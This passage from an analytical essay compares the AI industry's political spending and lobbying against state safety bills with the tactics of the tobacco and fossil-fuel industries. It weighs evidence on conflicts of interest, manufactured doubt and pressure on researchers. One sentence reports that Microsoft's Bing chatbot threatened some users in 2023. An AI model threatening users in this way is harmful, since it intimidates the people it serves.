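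Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, since someone who asks for more evidence may be right that there is too little. The 2024 letter also came from legislators, not companies. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who makes the argument as one camp. Their finding about conflicts of interest is more concrete. Five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed ties to businesses that AI rules might affect. The five included a Meta vice president and Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom had named as an adviser.

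*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of conduct. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper looked for signs that companies had bent regulation to their own interests and identified 27 patterns that resemble the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. It drew on 100 news articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, according to TUN's *Study*, a news report on the paper. News articles can show that companies use a method, but nearly every regulated industry lobbies officials, so lobbying makes AI companies no more like tobacco companies than like many other businesses.

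*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group that Newsom appointed after he vetoed SB 1047, uses the examples of tobacco and oil to argue for disclosure and independent checks. But it states that it is not suggesting AI companies share those industries' motives.

Some critics think the comparison fails because AI companies emphasize the dangers of their products instead of playing them down. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives instead exaggerate future catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the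 Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that the companies describe the harm their models will do while acting as if they could not prevent it.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in building new language models, and none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a later warning from AI executives and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Months afterwards, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably did not plan this together.

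Kayser-Bril's theory fits the American cases poorly. Wiener and Bores wrote bills about catastrophes that some executives had warned of, and other companies and investors then paid to stop those bills. Even if the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they gave legislators a reason to attempt it. The House members who opposed SB 1047 also complained, as he does, that extreme scenarios draw attention away from current harms, so that argument can help the industry too.

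### The three industries side by side

The table shows older sums in 2024 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. It shows the AI sums as reported, since recent inflation would change them only slightly.

| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against scientists | Paid critics, a lawsuit and pressure in Congress over Stanton Glantz's $1.3 million grant | Accusations of misconduct against Ben Santer | The main campaigns were against bills and a sponsor |
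| Action against officials | Lawsuits and lobbying against the EPA and the FDA | A private memo to the White House about replacing Robert Watson | Lobbying of Governors Newsom and Hochul |
| Action against sponsors | Advertisements against John McCain's bill; Mike Synar had several groups of opponents | Groups with industry funding made Bob Inglis's climate policy harder to defend | $8 million of advertising against Alex Bores |
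| How openly | Advertisements and lawsuits in company names, but also front groups and hidden payments | A coalition memo, a private fax and support for think tanks | Super PACs name their donors; issue nonprofits usually do not |
| How united the industry was | United against McCain's final bill, divided over the 2009 tobacco law | Divided over Waxman-Markey | Divided over safety laws |
| Sums spent | At least $370 million on outside research by 1986; $77–96 million on advertising against McCain's bill | $935 million on climate lobbying in 2009–10, by all sides | At least $54 million by Leading the Future |
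| Money on the other side | Smaller advertising campaigns by health groups | Environmental groups and renewable energy companies, outspent about ten to one from 2000 to 2016; some larger companies also lobbied for climate bills | More than $63 million by Public First, on its own count; $19 million supported Bores |
| Outcome | Glantz kept his grant; McCain's bill failed; Congress regulated cigarettes in 2009 | Santer's findings stood; Watson lost his post; Waxman-Markey failed | Newsom vetoed SB 1047; Hochul weakened the RAISE Act; Bores lost, but Wiener and Manny Rutinel won |

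The sums measure different things, so they do not show which industry tried hardest. The climate figure includes spending by companies that wanted a law, and the AI figure leaves out most lobbying.

Measuring the spending as a share of industry revenue would be no fairer. Leading the Future's money was mostly personal, so dividing it by AI companies' sales would confuse the donors with the firms they run or own shares in. The climate lobbying came from many industries. The tobacco advertisements are more usefully compared with the cost of McCain's bill, since the companies spent about $1 on them for every $10,000 to $13,000 the bill would have cost them.

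The tobacco and fossil-fuel cases share people as well as methods. Frederick Seitz, for example, had advised RJ Reynolds before he accused Santer. Leading the Future's closest personnel links are to the cryptocurrency industry.

### Do AI companies deny harms they know about?

Cigarette and oil companies made public statements that contradicted what they knew privately. In 1954, cigarette companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put people's health before every other business consideration, although they had privately accepted studies linking smoking to cancer, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. In 1980, the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate change, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could stop world economic growth. Exxon's scientists forecast later warming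 with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, the California report notes, while the company called such forecasts speculative.

Unlike the cigarette companies of 1954, frontier AI developers have published a good deal of evidence that their own products could be dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them. Google reported that one of its models had passed an early warning level for helping with cyberattacks.

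Other opponents of safety bills do dismiss the danger. Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 science fiction, and Andrew Ng, who campaigned against it, had once compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) cite Ng's remark and Sam Altman's statement that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but acknowledge that such statements do not prove a strategy. Someone who sincerely thinks a danger is remote is not repeating what the cigarette companies did, unless he is hiding evidence to the contrary.

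The strongest objection to this difference is that developers choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues point out that the company never published a report on what went wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta staff members gave to Congress. The four said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The allegations do not concern frontier models, but they are about a company that now spends heavily on state elections.

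Lawyers also commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, because the other side could use the documents in court. A company that takes this advice may have few damaging documents because it never studied the dangers. Outsiders first saw large numbers of internal tobacco files 40 years after the "Frank Statement", so the absence of similar files from AI companies proves little yet. Employees who compared internal risk estimates with published ones could provide much better evidence, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

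### Do experts agree on the danger?

Scientists agreed fairly quickly on the harm from cigarettes. Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and the Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964.

AI experts agree about some harms and disagree about others. The California report relies on an international review by 96 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, which found clear evidence that AI contributes to scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions and privacy violations. The review found growing but unclear evidence for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act mainly addressed this second group of harms.

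Scientists once disagreed about climate change and second-hand smoke as well. When companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, the IPCC had not yet concluded that humans were changing the climate. An opponent of climate laws could honestly have called the science uncertain, but waiting for agreement still did harm. Casper and colleagues add that researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it.

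Tobacco and climate change are famous as cases where the warnings proved correct, so they cannot show that the warnings about AI are right. A fair test would also include dangers that experts feared but that never arrived. The evidence also differs, because doctors could count deaths among smokers, while the predicted AI catastrophes have not happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say there are no past data with which to check estimates of the risk from very advanced AI.

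Casper and colleagues have a response to scientific uncertainty that does not depend on the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. They separate rules about what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how it must do it, such as requirements to label food, keep records or report incidents. Although scientific uncertainty is a reason to hesitate over a ban, it supports adopting a reporting rule, because the reports will reduce the uncertainty.

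By this reasoning, opponents had a better case against SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models than against its incident-reporting requirement. SB 53 kept the reporting requirement and dropped the ban. Reporting rules still have drawbacks, including the chance that someone will use the records to justify a stricter law or a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people.

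### Is the doubt manufactured?

To create doubt about the dangers of smoking, cigarette companies funded a research council that presented itself as independent. By 1986, it had spent more than $130 million, and its grants had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla report that lawyers often chose the projects, and that they refused any proposal that accepted smoking was dangerous and looked for work that blamed lung disease on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

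Disagreement about AI catastrophes does not depend on company money in the way it did in the tobacco and fossil-fuel cases. More than a hundred employees of frontier AI developers supported SB 1047. And if almost every professor of AI ethics has had some tie to a technology company, those ties alone cannot explain why some of them are worried and others are not.

Companies can influence a field even if all its researchers are honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that a company can fund scientists who already agree with it, without interfering in their work. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and train students, which shifts the balance of opinion in the company's favor. Researchers could test for this by comparing the conclusions of scientists with and without company funding. Studies of second-hand smoke did this and found that scientists with tobacco money were less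 likely to report a link with lung cancer. For AI, Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties but did not compare researchers' conclusions.

A company can also choose the standard of proof. In one study of whether Facebook improved users' well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10 percent of the time. Meta and outside academics used a stricter standard when they studied possible harm to the 2020 election. People who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Trump, a difference that chance would produce 1.5 percent of the time. That figure rose to 7.6 percent after the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, so they did not count the effect, though it would have passed the 10 percent test. The correction is good practice, so the fair criticism is that the standard for benefits was looser.

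Most of this evidence is about social media. For language models, Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked Google documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult public relations staff on certain subjects. Such pressure on employees could well make published research more favourable to the company, but it does not show that the wider dispute about catastrophic risk is artificial.

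Readers cannot tell from an argument's wording whether someone manufactured it. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal" risks, meaning risks beyond those of earlier technology. Newsom's experts also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they concluded from the lack of evidence that the state should require companies to disclose more.

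### Are sponsors punished as a warning?

This part of the charge fits AI better than tobacco. The campaign against Bores made other legislators who worked on AI nervous, but it is not known whether any of them dropped a bill.

The tobacco record has no clear case of the industry making an example of a legislator to warn others. Synar had other powerful opponents, and McCain easily won re-election. Philip Morris did plan such a warning, but to health agencies that funded research it disliked.

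The campaign against Bores resembles Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter more than it resembles the tobacco industry's campaigns. The tobacco comparison makes it sound more sinister but doesn't explain how it works.

A defender of the comparison can answer that the older industries wanted the same result but had fewer legal means of getting it before 2010. Senator Mitch McConnell promised that the tobacco industry would run ads supporting colleagues who killed McCain's bill. If an industry can reward legislators for blocking a law, other legislators will understand that supporting one may hurt them politically.

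### Weak federal laws in place of state laws

Tobacco companies also preferred a mild national rule to stronger state ones. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry a single line saying that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each pack. According to the California report, weaker federal regulation then overrode state efforts to deal with the harm.

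Leading the Future also wants one federal framework in place of state laws. This resemblance can exist without anyone having lied about a danger, because a company has ordinary commercial reasons to prefer a single rule whether its product is deadly or harmless.

The comparison with the cigarette warning holds only if the federal AI rule is weak. The budget clause the House passed in 2025 contained no safety rules, so it offered even less than cigarette smokers got in 1966. The 2026 House draft, however, was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. The cigarette warning is a good reason to read the federal text closely, but not to assume that every federal law will be a trick.

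### Companies that pay for the other side

Nothing in Glantz's case matched Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action or the money other donors spent to support Bores. The American Cancer Society's payment to rescue part of Glantz's project was worth only about $150,000 in today's money.

The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries also divided once a law seemed likely, as they did over the 2009 tobacco law and Waxman-Markey. Philip Morris had a commercial reason to support the tobacco law, because limits on advertising can protect a company that already sells the most. A skeptic could see a similar commercial motive in Anthropic's position.

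The timing counts against that reading, though not decisively. Philip Morris supported the law 55 years after the "Frank Statement", when the harm was beyond dispute. Anthropic called for binding rules when experts still disagreed about the danger and it could have joined the other large developers in opposing them.

Spending by both sides also does not guarantee a balanced result. Both Waxman-Markey and Bores failed despite having wealthy supporters. One possible explanation of Meng and Rode's results is that blocking a law is generally easier than passing one. If so, equal spending will favour the law's opponents.

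### Scientists as targets

In the cases above, the AI industry spent money to oppose bills and Bores, not to attack a scientist's grant or reputation. Leading the Future planned to answer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, but that is very different from trying to end a scientist's funding.

One episode at Google comes closer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the company fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract published work on problems with large language models. But Google was her employer, so it could act without lobbying or advertising.

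That power may explain part of the difference. Philip Morris had to work through Congress and paid critics because it did not employ Glantz and could not keep him from the evidence he needed. AI companies employ many of the leading researchers and control the models and data that outsiders want to study. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that limiting access is a powerful way for a technology company to prevent unwelcome findings. Campaign-finance reports would not show a refusal of access.

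A hidden campaign would also be hard to detect this early, just as the one behind the 1995 advertisement against Glantz's grant was for newspaper readers.

But the companies' control has limits. Hinton and Bengio both publicly supported SB 1047, and outside researchers don't need Meta's permission to test the models it has released for public download.
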